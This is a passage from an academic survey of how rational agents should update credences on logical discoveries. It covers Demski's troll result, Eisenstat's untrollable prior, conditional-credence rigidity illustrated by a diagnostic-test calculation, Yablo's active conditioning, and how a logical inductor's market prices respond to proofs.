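| not-p and q | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| neither | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Her credence in p | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The proof of q restores her original credence in p. The speaker misled her by proving that p implies q and keeping quiet about the stronger fact that q is true anyway.

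An agent who expects this can avoid it. If she knows that the next proof, whatever it is, will lower her credence in p to 1/3, her current credence of 1/2 violates the weak General Reflection Principle, because 1/2 is not an average of credences that are all 1/3. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket on p for 50 cents and buy it back for 33 after the proof. Her full evidence will be that the speaker chose to prove that p implies q. If she knows that the speaker always picks a theorem for q, she can infer q and leave her credence in p at 1/2.

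### Demski's result

The computer scientist Abram Demski showed how general the problem is in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. A "troll" here is somebody who tries to manipulate an agent's credences by choosing which true theorems to prove to her. The simplest version of the result, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, concerns an agent with credences in all the sentences of Peano arithmetic. It makes three assumptions:

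- A computer program could calculate her credences.
- They satisfy the probability axioms as far as "and", "or", "not" and "if" are concerned.
- She gives no theorem a credence of 0.

Under these assumptions, a troll can use theorems alone to push her credence in any sentence p that she is unsure of as close to 0 or 1 as the troll likes. The troll needs a theorem t with c(t | p) of at most 1/2. If there were none, every theorem would have a credence above 1/2 given p, and its negation a credence below 1/2, so one could use her credences to sort provable sentences from refutable ones. No program that always finishes can do this for all of arithmetic, so a suitable t must exist. Since t is a theorem, "if p then t" is one too, and learning it at least halves her odds on p. Her new credences satisfy the same assumptions, so the troll can repeat the process.

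Garber's calculator holds only a few sentences, so a troll would eventually run out of implications to prove. This offers limited protection, since ten implications at 1/2 each would still lower a credence of 1/2 to about 0.001.

Conditionalizing on the fact that a theorem is provable, instead of on the theorem itself, doesn't help either. Demski proves a similar result for agents who do this and know some basic logic of provability. Such an agent knows that a refutable claim provably implies everything. A proof that p implies t is therefore certain to exist if p is refutable, but might not exist otherwise, so finding one makes her more confident that p is refutable. For some sentences, the troll can keep her credence swinging between values near 0 and near 1 forever.

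These agents also can't protect themselves by predicting the troll. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski describes a troll that goes through all the theorems of arithmetic in turn and proves that p implies each one, where p is a sentence that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. To keep her credence in p from falling to 0, an agent would have to give a positive probability to a complete and consistent theory that includes all of arithmetic, and no computable credences of this kind can do that. She could still fail with far more computing power than the troll. She is safe only from implications whose conclusions she has already proved herself.

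Demski was less worried about malicious colleagues than about the agent's own proof search, which might happen to find theorems in a misleading order. The result doesn't show that a typical order is misleading, and Demski hoped that credences might still settle for a broad class of orders.

### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a prior, or set of starting credences, that a troll cannot manipulate in this way. *An Untrollable Mathematician* constructs it from a fixed, nonzero probability μ(s) for each sentence s. The agent imagines nature drawing sentences one at a time with these probabilities, discarding any that contradict earlier announcements by truth-functional logic alone, and announcing the rest. Her credence in p is the probability that p appears in the infinite sequence of announcements.

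When the agent sees the first proof, of a sentence s, she conditionalizes on "the first announcement is s". She treats the second proof as the second announcement, and so on. Each time, she learns that nature has announced a theorem, which is a different claim from the theorem itself.

Until something she has heard settles whether p is true, either p or not-p could be the next announcement, so her credence in p must stay between μ(p) and 1 − μ(not-p).

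A small example shows why the old trick stops working. Suppose that only p, q and their negations matter, that all four are equally likely to be drawn, and that the agent has heard that p implies q. If p is drawn next, p is true. If not-p or not-q is drawn, p is false. If q is drawn, p still has an even chance. Her credence in p is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.375, down from 0.5 before the announcement. But if q and not-q are each a hundred times less likely to be drawn than p or not-p, her credence falls only to about 0.4975. Because the probabilities of drawing each sentence must sum to 1, a troll who keeps finding new conclusions soon has to use ones that are very unlikely to be drawn, and these barely change her credence.

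For the same reason, her credences converge, and their limits depend only on which sentences she hears, not on their order. If she eventually hears every theorem of arithmetic, these limits will be coherent. Logical inductors also resist trolls, although they are not strictly Bayesian.

The protection is weak for most sentences, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), Demski's drawn version of the argument. Fewer than a hundred sentences can have a value of μ above 0.01. For any other sentence, a troll can push the agent's credence down to 0.01 before it settles without breaching the guaranteed limits. Another reader called the method "a bit cheaty", because the agent always expects the next announcement to come from the same fixed distribution. Even after a thousand implications chosen to discredit p, she does not suspect that somebody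 is choosing them. The agent who recognises the speaker's selection and infers q is more sensible in this respect, but she needs to know how the speaker chooses.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) tries to extend the prior so that the agent can learn other regularities in what she hears. The extended prior also draws small programs at random, each of which accepts or rejects lists of sentences, and drops those that reject what the agent has already heard. The proposal is unfinished, partly because a program may accept everything so far and later reject both a sentence and its negation. The paper also identifies a limitation that Eisenstat's prior shares with Garber's model. The agent is certain from the start of every truth-functional tautology, however long, because nature never announces anything that contradicts truth-functional logic.

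## Whether old conditional credences survive a deduction

Demski's troll succeeds because an agent who conditionalizes leaves one part of her opinions alone. When a proof rules out the case in which p is true and t is false, she keeps her relative confidence in the remaining cases exactly as it was. Philosophers call this feature of conditionalization rigidity. If c stands for her credences before she learns E and c′ for her credences afterward, rigidity requires that for every claim X

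c′(X | E) = c(X | E).

Once an agent is certain of E, her credence in X equals her credence in X given E. If that conditional credence has not changed (rigidity), her new credence in X equals her old credence in X given E, as conditionalization requires. Jeffrey's probability kinematics also requires rigidity, for every member of its partition.

The three accounts of logical learning differ most over rigidity, the requirement that conditional credences stay fixed. Garber's physicist already has a credence in relativity conditional on its entailing the anomaly, and the derivation does not change that conditional credence. Pettigrew's agent keeps the relative weights of the worlds she has not ruled out. In both models, the agent learns from a logical discovery which possibilities remain, and she already knows what to think given those possibilities. But people often do a calculation to check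 a conditional judgment of this kind, and sometimes find that it was wrong.

### A doctor works out what a test result means

In an invented case, 1% of the people who take a test for a disease have it. The test is positive for 90% of the people with the disease and 9% of those without it. A doctor who knows all three figures has a credence of 0.8 that a person has the disease (D) given a positive result (P).

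Then she does the calculation. Of 10,000 people who take the test, 100 have the disease, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 who don't have it, 891 test positive. So 90 of the 981 positive results, or 9.2%, come from people with the disease.

The doctor has learned nothing about any patient, and her three figures are unchanged, but her credence in D given P has fallen from 0.8 to 0.092. Conditionalization implies that none of her credences should have changed if she gained no evidence. If she had learned P instead, her credence in D given P would have stayed at 0.8, by rigidity, and her credence in the disease would have become 0.8.

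The view that reasoning can change credences without new evidence fits this case best. On Dogramaci's rules, she may multiply 0.01 by 0.9 to get 0.009 for "D and P", multiply 0.99 by 0.09 to get 0.0891 for "P without D", and add the two to get 0.0981 for P. Dividing 0.009 by 0.0981 gives her new conditional credence, which replaces the old 0.8 without being calculated from it.

But the arithmetic shows only that the four figures conflict, not which one is wrong. A doctor whose 80% came from following up hundreds of her own patients would have good reason to keep it. She might conclude that about 29% of the people she tests have the disease, perhaps because she tests only those with symptoms.

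De Bona and Staffel (2022) list the base-rate fallacy, which is neglecting a figure like the 1% here, among the well-studied ways in which people are incoherent. Their *Updating Incoherent Credences* offers a way to choose, on which an agent with incoherent credences who "learns" a tautology moves to the nearest coherent ones. Their main measure of distance multiplies a change in a conditional credence by the probability of its condition. The smallest total change then equals the largest sum a bookmaker can be sure of winning from her when no stake exceeds $1.

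The table applies this measure to the doctor's credences. Each row changes one figure by enough to restore coherence and keeps the other three. Raising the 90% would not restore coherence, since even a test that detected every case would give only 10%. The calculations are not De Bona and Staffel's.

| Figure she changes | Old | New | Size of change | Size when weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease given a positive result | 80% | 9.2% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
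| People with the disease | 1% | 29% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Positive results among people without it | 9% | 0.2% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Without the weighting, the smallest change would be to keep the 80% and decide that the test hardly ever gives a false positive, which is absurd if the 9% comes from a large trial. With the weighting, the doctor gives up the 80%, as she should. However, the measure depends only on the numbers, so a doctor whose 80% rests on years of follow-up would have to give it up too. De Bona and Staffel intend the measure for people who don't know where their incoherence comes from. They say that someone who finds a particular mistake should correct it, even if a different change would be smaller by the measure.

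Their work also casts doubt on rigidity for empirical learning, because when someone's credences are incoherent, an old conditional credence may be part of the problem. In one of their examples, Clara has credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B without A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B, which is incoherent because the first two should sum to the third. She also has credence 0.3 in A given B. Planning to keep the 0.3 on learning B adds 13 cents to the loss a bookmaker can guarantee with $1 stakes, while planning to move to 4/9 adds nothing. Likewise, the doctor adds nearly 2 cents to the guaranteed loss if she plans to stay at 80% after a positive result, and nothing if she plans to move to 9.2%.

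### What the doctor might have learned

A defender of Garber can say that the doctor learned T, the sentence "these figures yield 9.2%". Rigidity then requires only that her credences conditional on T stay fixed. Her credence in D given P alone may therefore change, while her credence in D given both P and T can be 0.092 before and after she does the calculation.

Suppose she gave T a credence of 0.05, whatever the test result, and her credence in D was 0.092 given P and T, and 0.837 given P and not-T. Her credence in D given P was then 0.05 × 0.092 + 0.95 × 0.837, or about 0.8. Conditionalizing on T lowers it to 0.092.

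But her other credences rule this out. If she applies the three figures to a patient, the probability axioms already require her credence in D given P to be 0.092, whatever her credence in T. Her credence of 0.8 is therefore incoherent, and conditionalization gives her no guidance.

The defender could start the example later, after a patient's positive result has arrived. The doctor is now certain of P and has credence 0.8 in D. She accepts the three figures as facts about people who take the test but has not applied them to this patient. These credences are coherent, and she can conditionalize on T. But the incoherence still occurs earlier, since 0.8 was the wrong response to the result when it arrived.

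The model also gives an odd account of her mistake, because it treats the 0.8 as an average of the results she thought the calculation might give, much like a credence of 1/10 that a remote digit of π is a 2. Some doctors may think this way, but others notice that 90% of people with the disease test positive and infer that most people who test positive have the disease. Such a doctor was not unsure about the result of a calculation, because she did not realize there was one to do. Afterward she would say that she had been wrong, which someone who had given the digit a credence of 1/10 would have no reason to say.

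### Discoveries that nobody planned for

A more general difficulty arises when a doctor does not know there is a calculation to do. She has no credence in T, no credence in D given T, and no plan for what to think if she discovers T. Conditionalization seems to require both credences, and the Dutch book argument for it requires the plan.

Superconditionalization partly answers this, because it doesn't require an earlier credence in what the agent learns. As for the plan, Pettigrew says that the norms of updating govern an agent's "plans or intentions or dispositions". The doctor may well have been disposed to accept the result of any sum she checked, even if she had never thought about this one.

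One can also drop the plan and look only at the change itself. Huttegger starts from an earlier theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell about a single change of credences. If there are finitely many possibilities, one can represent the change as conditionalization as long as no possibility goes from a credence of 0 to a positive credence.

The doctor with a positive result meets this condition. Her credence that the patient is healthy rises from 0.2 to 0.908, a factor of about 4.5. Given the limit on how far conditionalizing can multiply a credence, we can represent her change as discovering something with a prior probability of at most 1/4.5, or 0.22.

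This shows that an unplanned discovery can be a case of conditionalization, but the condition is so weak that almost any change would meet it. If the doctor had misplaced a decimal point and moved to 92%, that change would have met it too. The weak General Reflection Principle is stricter because it compares an agent's present credences with all the credences she might come to have. A doctor who foresaw no change has no list of those possible credences, although an observer could draw one up for her. The reply therefore removes the objection that she *could not* have conditionalized, but it doesn't determine what her new credence should be.

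### The cost of computing the new credence

Even an agent with a complete plan may have to deduce what the plan implies, which raises the familiar threat of a regress.

Suppose the doctor has done most of the calculation. She has credence 0.0981 in P and 0.009 in "D and P", and she understands how the two sentences are related. She has not yet divided the second credence by the first, and she still plans to have credence 0.8 in D if the test is positive. She has no more worlds to rule out, because the sentences D, P and "D and P" allow only four coherent combinations of truth values, and she considers all four possible. Pettigrew's rule already requires her to plan on credence 0.092 instead.

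A bookmaker can exploit her in the meantime. She buys an $80 ticket on P for $7.85 and sells a $100 ticket on "D and P" for $0.90, which leaves her $6.95 down. If the result is negative, neither ticket pays. If it is positive, she collects $80 and, following her plan, spends it on a $100 ticket on D. If the patient has the disease, she collects $100 and pays it out on the ticket she sold. She loses $6.95 in every case, even though her only failure is not having done a division.

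One could add worlds in which the division gives a different answer, but this brings back the sentence T and the questions about it. Pettigrew's test for when to reason does not help much either. An agent who uses it must calculate how much reasoning would improve her decisions, so she must consider what she would choose after each possible result. This is easy for a digit of π, since the ten possible values can be treated alike. The doctor would have to consider how she would treat the patient if the division gave 5%, 10%, 50% and so on, and how likely each answer was, which would take longer than doing the division.

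The conditionalizer's best reply is that conditionalization is a norm on which credences an agent should end up with, not on how she should reach them. De Bona and Staffel say the same of their own proposal. The doctor may get to 0.092 by long division, a diagram or a calculator. She doesn't have to conditionalize on each step, so there is no regress. Similarly, Pettigrew's test can determine whether she ought to have done the sum without requiring her to apply the test.

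This reply is sound, but it changes what conditionalization can explain. Suppose the positive test result arrives at noon and the doctor does the calculation at one o'clock. A norm on results requires her credence in the disease to be 0.092 at noon. When she reaches that figure an hour later, she is making a correction that was due at noon, and her discovery does not count as an update under the norm. She also violates the norm for the whole hour, however difficult the calculation, so the norm requires a small-scale version of logical omniscience.

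Dogramaci's account is more useful for that hour. It permits each step of the doctor's sum as she takes it, and requires her to revise the 0.8 once she considers the figures together and ought to care about the answer. The two approaches are compatible if conditionalization sets the target credences and rules of reasoning describe how to reach them. But then the conditionalizer has to give up the claim that every rational change preserves the agent's old conditional credences, because the doctor reaches the target only by changing one of hers.

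### How a claim is true

Formal epistemologists have proposed other rules that let conditional credences change. One is Richard Bradley's Adams conditionalization, which takes a new conditional credence as input and adjusts the rest. McNamara (2024) presents it as roughly the converse of Jeffrey's rule.

A doctor who was coherent from the start might have credence 0.0981 in P and 0.8 in D given P. If she adopts 0.092 as her new credence in D given P, Bradley's rule leaves her credence in P at 0.0981. It moves her credence in "D and P" from 0.0785 to 0.009 and her credence in "P without D" from 0.0196 to 0.0891. The rule sensibly passes the correction on to her other opinions, but someone must work out the 0.092 before she can apply it.

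Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, objects to rigidity itself. In the paper's main example, Al and Betty each toss a fair coin. In every version, an onlooker becomes certain that at least one coin landed heads, but her credences about each coin should depend on how she learns this.

| How she finds out | Al's coin landed heads | Betty's coin landed heads | Both did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she finds out | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
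| A sign says it is not the case that neither landed heads | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| She sees one coin land heads but cannot tell whose it is | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| She sees a coin lying heads up twice, perhaps the same one | 7/8 | 7/8 | 3/4 |

(The last row assumes that each coin has a 3/4 chance of being one she saw.) Her original credence that both landed heads, given that at least one did, was 1/3. Only the sign leaves it at 1/3. In the other two versions, she learns that the claim is true and also gets a hint about which facts make it true. Yablo calls evidence with such hints active and evidence without them inert. Conditionalization works for inert evidence, but we can't tell which evidence is inert without already knowing what the new credences should be.

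Yablo's alternative, active conditioning, averages over what the observation might have shown. If O₁ to Oₙ are the possibilities for this, then

new c(X) = new c(O₁) × old c(X | O₁) + … + new c(Oₙ) × old c(X | Oₙ).

When the onlooker sees one coin land heads, that coin is equally likely to be Al's or Betty's, and in either case the other coin has a 1/2 chance of heads. Her credence that both landed heads is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. This calculation has the form of probability kinematics, so the rule is still rigid, but it preserves her credences conditional on what she observed rather than on the claim she learned.

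A traditional Bayesian can answer that the onlooker learned more than that at least one coin landed heads. If she saw the left coin, she can conditionalize on "the left coin landed heads" and get 1/2. Yablo accepts that nothing is definitively wrong with this reply, but thinks that a full description of someone's evidence would often be bafflingly complex, and that nobody could tell in advance what it supported. The reply seems entirely adequate when she sees one coin, but it is less convincing for the two sightings, where her credences depend on how alike the coins looked and how far apart in time she saw them.

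Active conditioning does not directly apply to the doctor. Yablo's examples all concern empirical learning, and claims true in the same possible worlds still have the same probability. Every theorem therefore has probability 1, and the doctor's three figures determine the fourth before she does the sum. Yablo does hold, however, that logically equivalent sentences can differ as evidence. In an example from Stephan Krämer, a patient whose ankle hurts hears that it is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is equivalent to "sprained", but it might raise her credence in a break from 0.5 to 0.75, because it suggests that the examination may have revealed one. She responds to the suggestion even if she sees at once that the sentences are equivalent, so she is not learning any logic.

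One can extend the idea to proofs, although Yablo does not. Suppose a mathematician has credence 1/2 in each of two conjectures and treats them as independent. If she proves that they are not both false, by an argument that gives no clue about which is true, her credence that both are true should rise from 1/4 to 1/3. If she instead remembers that a colleague picked one at random and proved it, but has forgotten which, it should rise to 1/2. How an agent learns a logical fact can matter as much as how she learns an empirical one. But the mathematician learns something new about the conjectures, whereas the doctor corrects a judgment she already had.

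Yablo treats updating, like deductive inference, as something people do well or badly, and an update rule as a tool for doing it well. By that standard, it is not very interesting that one can choose suitable evidence and earlier credences after the fact and so represent a change as conditionalization. This applies to the claim that the doctor conditionalized on "these figures yield 9.2%". The description may fit, but a doctor who did not know there was a sum to do could not have used it to find her new credence. De Bona and Staffel would reply that a norm on results does not have to be usable in this way, so the disagreement is partly about what an update rule is for.

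### Five cases compared

The table sets the doctor's corrected calculation beside four other kinds of logical learning.

| Case | Conditionalizing on a sentence | Ruling out impossible worlds | Reasoning without new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reported entailment | Gives a definite answer if she already has credences in the entailment and the report | Gives the same answer; if she doubts the report, she keeps some worlds where it is wrong | Treats the report as ordinary new evidence |
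| A truth table filled in row by row | Requires certainty of the formula from the start; she can doubt only that it is a logical truth | Raises her credence with each row, but her other credences may drift | Allows provisional credences until the table is complete |
| A computed digit | Moves her from 1/10 to 1 in the digit she finds | Removes the worlds with any other digit | Permits certainty on the basis of the calculation |
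| A newly grasped compound sentence | Offers no sentence to conditionalize on | Removes the worlds that break the connection, but often leaves her new credences open | Requires her to make her credences fit, but often leaves open which to change |
| A corrected calculation | Works only if her old figure was a coherent guess about the sum | Requires the right figure before she does the sum, unless she has worlds where the sum comes out differently | Replaces the old figure, if her other figures have better support |

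## How a logical inductor responds to a proof

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts with a test that credences should pass over the long run, whereas the other three accounts start with a way of changing credences. The paper then constructs an algorithm that passes the test. The algorithm assigns every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a number between 0 and 1, and recomputes these numbers each day while a theorem prover runs alongside it. Its response to a proof follows from the test, which is related to the Dutch book argument, rather than from a special rule for proofs.

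### Sentences as shares

A logical inductor uses market prices as its credences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the inductor's credence in Goldbach's conjecture is 0.98 on day 50, a trader can buy a share that day for 98 cents, or sell one for 98 cents and owe $1 if the conjecture is true.

The theorems come from a deductive process, which is a list of sentences that can grow each day but never loses any. Dₙ is the list on day n. The only other requirement is that some program can produce the list. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, suggests thinking of the process as a theorem prover for a trusted set of axioms. In the standard example of Garrabrant and colleagues, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A theorem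 whose shortest proof has a million characters joins this list on day one million, and a logical inductor is meant to price it sensibly long before then.

Traders may hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. The theory values these shares using worlds, each of which assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A plausible world may still be logically impossible, much like Pettigrew's personally possible worlds.

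A logical inductor's prices need not be consistent with propositional logic. For example, a sentence and its double negation may have different prices on a given day, although they have the same truth value in every plausible world.

### The test

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, based on prices up to and including that day's. One simple trader compares a sentence with its double negation, buys the cheaper one and sells the other, in amounts equal to the difference in price. It can make money without information about whether the sentence is true.

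Only efficiently computable traders count, meaning those whose time to produce the strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The amounts they trade must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price of 50 cents or more. It would then trade at every price, so no price would settle the market. If the amounts vary continuously, the trader's purchases must shrink to zero before they become sales, so there is a price at which it doesn't trade.

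A trader's total on each day is its cash plus the value of its shares, calculated separately for each world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these totals, across all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the sentence joins the list on day 10, the trader can never lose more than the $4.50 it spent on the first nine shares. From day 10 on, its shares are worth $1 each in every plausible world and it gains another 50 cents each day, so these prices fail the test.

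The test is milder than the Dutch book test, since a market can lose money on any number of bad bets as long as its total losses stay bounded. It is stricter in another way, because a trader can exploit the market without a guaranteed profit. If the price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute sank toward 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, and there would always be a plausible world in which all its shares pay out in full. This would count as exploitation even though the deductive process never proves the sentence. The price of such a sentence therefore cannot tend to 0, and by a similar argument it cannot tend to 1.

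### One day of the algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one. On day n their algorithm works as follows.

1. It receives the new theorems. Worlds that conflict with them are no longer plausible.
2. It takes the first n traders from a fixed, endless list that includes every efficiently computable trader.
3. It enters each trader many times, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. For each entry it works out what the trader's holdings would be worth in every plausible world, and scales down the day's trade if that trade could push the losses past the budget in any of them. If the trader's original, unscaled trades have already lost the whole budget in a world that was plausible at the time, that entry drops out for good.
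4. It adds all these trades together into one combined strategy. The trader in position k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so traders further down the list count for less.
5. It searches for prices at which the combined strategy would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever the truth values of the sentences.

Suitable prices always exist. One can adjust each price by adding the number of shares the combined strategy would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping the result between 0 and 1. Because the strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the strategy can only buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither trade can make a profit. The algorithm tries sets of fractions until it finds one close enough to such a set of prices.

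The permitted gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than $1, so the combined strategy never gains more than that. If any single trader exploited the market, the combined strategy would too, because it always includes a fixed fraction of that trader's holdings and can lose at most $2 on all the other entries together. So no trader exploits the market, and the prices pass the test.

A new theorem enters the calculation only through the budgets, by changing which trades the traders can afford. None of these steps applies Bayes' rule to the theorem. The algorithm searches for new prices each day instead of revising yesterday's, although traders' strategies may refer to yesterday's prices and their holdings depend on them. The search in the last step considers every assignment of truth values, including those that contradict the theorem.

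### A digit of π before and after its proof

Let S be the sentence "the trillionth digit of π is a 7", and suppose that S is true. Traders might not trade S in the early days. Its price is then 0, because the algorithm gives that price to every sentence that nobody trades.

A small invented market shows what can happen later. It has two traders with equal weight, and its prices are exact fixed points.

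- The frequency trader relies on the fact that about one digit in ten is a 7. At a price of p it buys 4 × (0.1 − p) shares of S each day, which means that it sells when p is above 0.1. It ignores the list of theorems and has a budget of $2.
- The theorem trader buys one share a day in every sentence on the list, at any price.

| Day | Price of S | Frequency trader's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the proof | 0.10 | none |
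| Day of the proof | 0.35 | $0.65 |
| One day later | 0.35 | $1.30 |
| Two days later | 0.35 | $1.95 |
| Three days later | 0.95 | $2.00 |
| Four days later | 1.00 | $2.00 |

Before the proof, only the frequency trader trades S, and it stops when the price is 0.10. When S joins the list, the theorem trader starts buying one share a day. The price rises to 0.35, where the frequency trader sells one share a day. In every world that is still plausible, the frequency trader must pay $1 for each share it sold, so it loses 65 cents per share. After three days it has 5 cents of its budget left and can afford to sell a whole share only at 95 cents. Then it drops out, and the price goes to 1 because nobody is selling.

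The budget limit never constrains the theorem trader, because buying S carries no risk after the proof. This difference between the two traders drives the price up. In the full algorithm, the frequency trader would also trade with larger budgets at smaller weights, so the price would take longer to rise.

The price may lag for another reason, which is that useful traders can arrive late. Suppose the theorem trader is twentieth on the list. The algorithm ignores it until day 20 and then gives it a total weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If nobody else trades in S on day n, the price p has to satisfy only

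2⁻²⁰ × (1 − p) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ.

On day 20, any price is allowed. The price must be at least 0.50 on day 21 and at least about 0.97 on day 25. Even a simple trader could come much later than twentieth in a list of all efficient programs.

A theorem can also move prices long after it is proved, when a trader that uses it joins the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore claim to solve the problem of old evidence only in a weak sense. Over time, the prices reflect more of the patterns in what was already on the list. But the algorithm finds those patterns by going through every efficient program, which doesn't explain how Einstein came up with general relativity.

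The proof of one sentence affects the prices of others by the same mechanism. Suppose the prices of two conjectures p and q are 0.70 and 0.50 when "p implies q" joins the list. A trader can now sell a share of p for 70 cents and buy a share of q for 50. In every plausible world, the share of q pays out whenever the trader owes anything on p, so the trader gains at least 20 cents. These trades push the price of p down and the price of q up until p is no longer much more expensive than q. Where the two prices settle depends on the other traders' strategies and budgets.

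### Which guarantees cover a single day

The test doesn't restrict S's price on the day S is proved. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed in any way on any finite number of days. Their example sets every price to 0 on day 23. A trader could exploit such a day, but only for a limited sum. Every general result about logical inductors is therefore about the long run.

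Two of these results apply to each sentence separately. According to the convergence theorem, the price of every sentence converges to a limit. If the price of a conjecture kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60. It would make 20 cents on every swing and never hold more than one share, so it would exploit the market. The theorem holds for every deductive process, even one that proves theorems in a misleading order, so Demski's troll cannot keep an inductor's prices swinging forever.

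By the limit coherence theorem, the limiting prices also obey the probability axioms, with every theorem counted as a logical truth. The price of S must therefore eventually go to 1 after the proof. If it settled at 0.90, a trader could buy a share every day for a certain profit of 10 cents each. The axioms also constrain the prices of sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. For example, if p provably implies q, the limiting price of p is no higher than that of q.

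Neither theorem gives a date, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every sentence, deadlines after which its price will stay above 0.9, 0.99 and so on if it is a theorem. Such a program would make it possible to tell theorems from other sentences, which no program can do for a theory as strong as arithmetic. One could search for a proof of a sentence while checking its price at each deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, it will meet every deadline and the search will eventually find a proof. If it is unprovable, its price stays a certain distance below 1, so it will eventually miss a deadline.

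### Prices that run ahead of the proofs

Other results concern the price on day n of the nth sentence in an infinite list. According to provability induction, if an efficient program can generate a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms do not prove this in general. One can prove it for any particular input by running the program, but this may take far longer than n days for the nth input. The sentences "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" are still easy to write down. If their prices kept dropping below 0.90, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and make at least 10 cents. So the prices must eventually stay high before the proofs arrive, and a proof late in the list hardly changes the price of the sentence it proves.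 Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the others.

The digits of π are different, because presumably no efficient program can pick out the true sentences in the list "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7". Suppose that sevens make up a tenth of these digits, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can select a part of the list where sevens are more or less common. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.10, the usual credence in an uncomputed digit. If a proof later shows that the digit is a 7, the price has to rise from about 0.10 toward 1.

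Prices on such lists also come to fit the logical relations between sentences before anyone knows which sentences are true. On day n, the sum of the prices of the ten possible values of digit number 10ⁿ tends to 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a similar case in which exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true. Discoveries may raise some of the seven prices and lower others, but their sum eventually stays close to 3.

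S is the twelfth sentence on the list of digits. These results cover only what happens as n grows, so they don't determine the price of S on day 12 or any other day.

Provability induction can constrain an inductor's prices on the day of a proof, although Garrabrant and colleagues do not draw this consequence. Suppose an efficient program can produce the deductive process, and the process adds at least one new theorem each day. The program can then write out a sequence whose nth sentence is the first new theorem of day n. The price of that sentence on day n, the day of its proof, must tend to 1. Long delays after a proof therefore occur mostly in an inductor's early days, but nobody can say in general when those days end.

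### Conditional prices

Prices have a conditional form, which resembles conditional credence. Writing Pₙ(X) for the price of X on day n, the conditional price of X given E is

Pₙ(X | E) = Pₙ(X & E) / Pₙ(E),

as long as the price of "X and E" is below the price of E. Otherwise the conditional price is 1. The cap is necessary because the prices might not yet reflect how "and" works. In one example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the price of "X and E" on day 17 is 0.12 and the price of E is 0.01. Without the cap, the price of X given E would be 1,200%.

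Despite such oddities, conditional prices behave well in the long run. The closure theorem states that if one replaces every price a logical inductor assigns, on every day, with the corresponding price given a sentence E, the new prices form a logical inductor for the original deductive process with E added to its list. The same holds if one conditions on a growing list of sentences, using the first n on day n, provided that an efficient program can write out the list. One could therefore start with an inductor that has no mathematical axioms and get an inductor for Peano arithmetic by conditioning on the Peano axioms.

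The proof uses bets that have no effect if E is false. Suppose the price of E is 0.80 and the price of "X and E" is 0.40, so the price of X given E is 0.50. A trader buys one share of "X and E" for 40 cents and pays for it by selling half a share of E. If E is false, nobody owes anything. If E and X are both true, the trader collects $1 and pays out 50 cents, for a gain of 50 cents. If E is true and X is false, the trader loses 50 cents. So when E is true, the trade has the same result as buying X for 50 cents.

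So if some trader could exploit the conditional prices, another trader could copy it with bets of this kind and exploit the original prices, which is impossible. The copying would fail if the price of E approached 0, but that cannot happen when E is consistent with the axioms. On days when the cap applies, the copying trader stops buying. This gives up no profit, because the trader it copies is paying $1 for shares that can never be worth more.

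A deductive process can have many logical inductors, and the theorem shows only that these conditional prices form one of them. It does not imply that the original market will move to these prices when E appears on that market's own list.

It also gives no useful guarantee when E turns out to be refutable. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of Fermat's last theorem. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if the theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. After the proof, anything at all follows from its being false. Before the proof joins the list, an inductor's prices given that the theorem is false may well be sensible, since it is still false in some plausible worlds. But this isn't guaranteed, because adding a refutable sentence to the list eventually leaves no plausible worlds. No trader can then exploit any prices, so any prices pass the test.

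### Expected future prices

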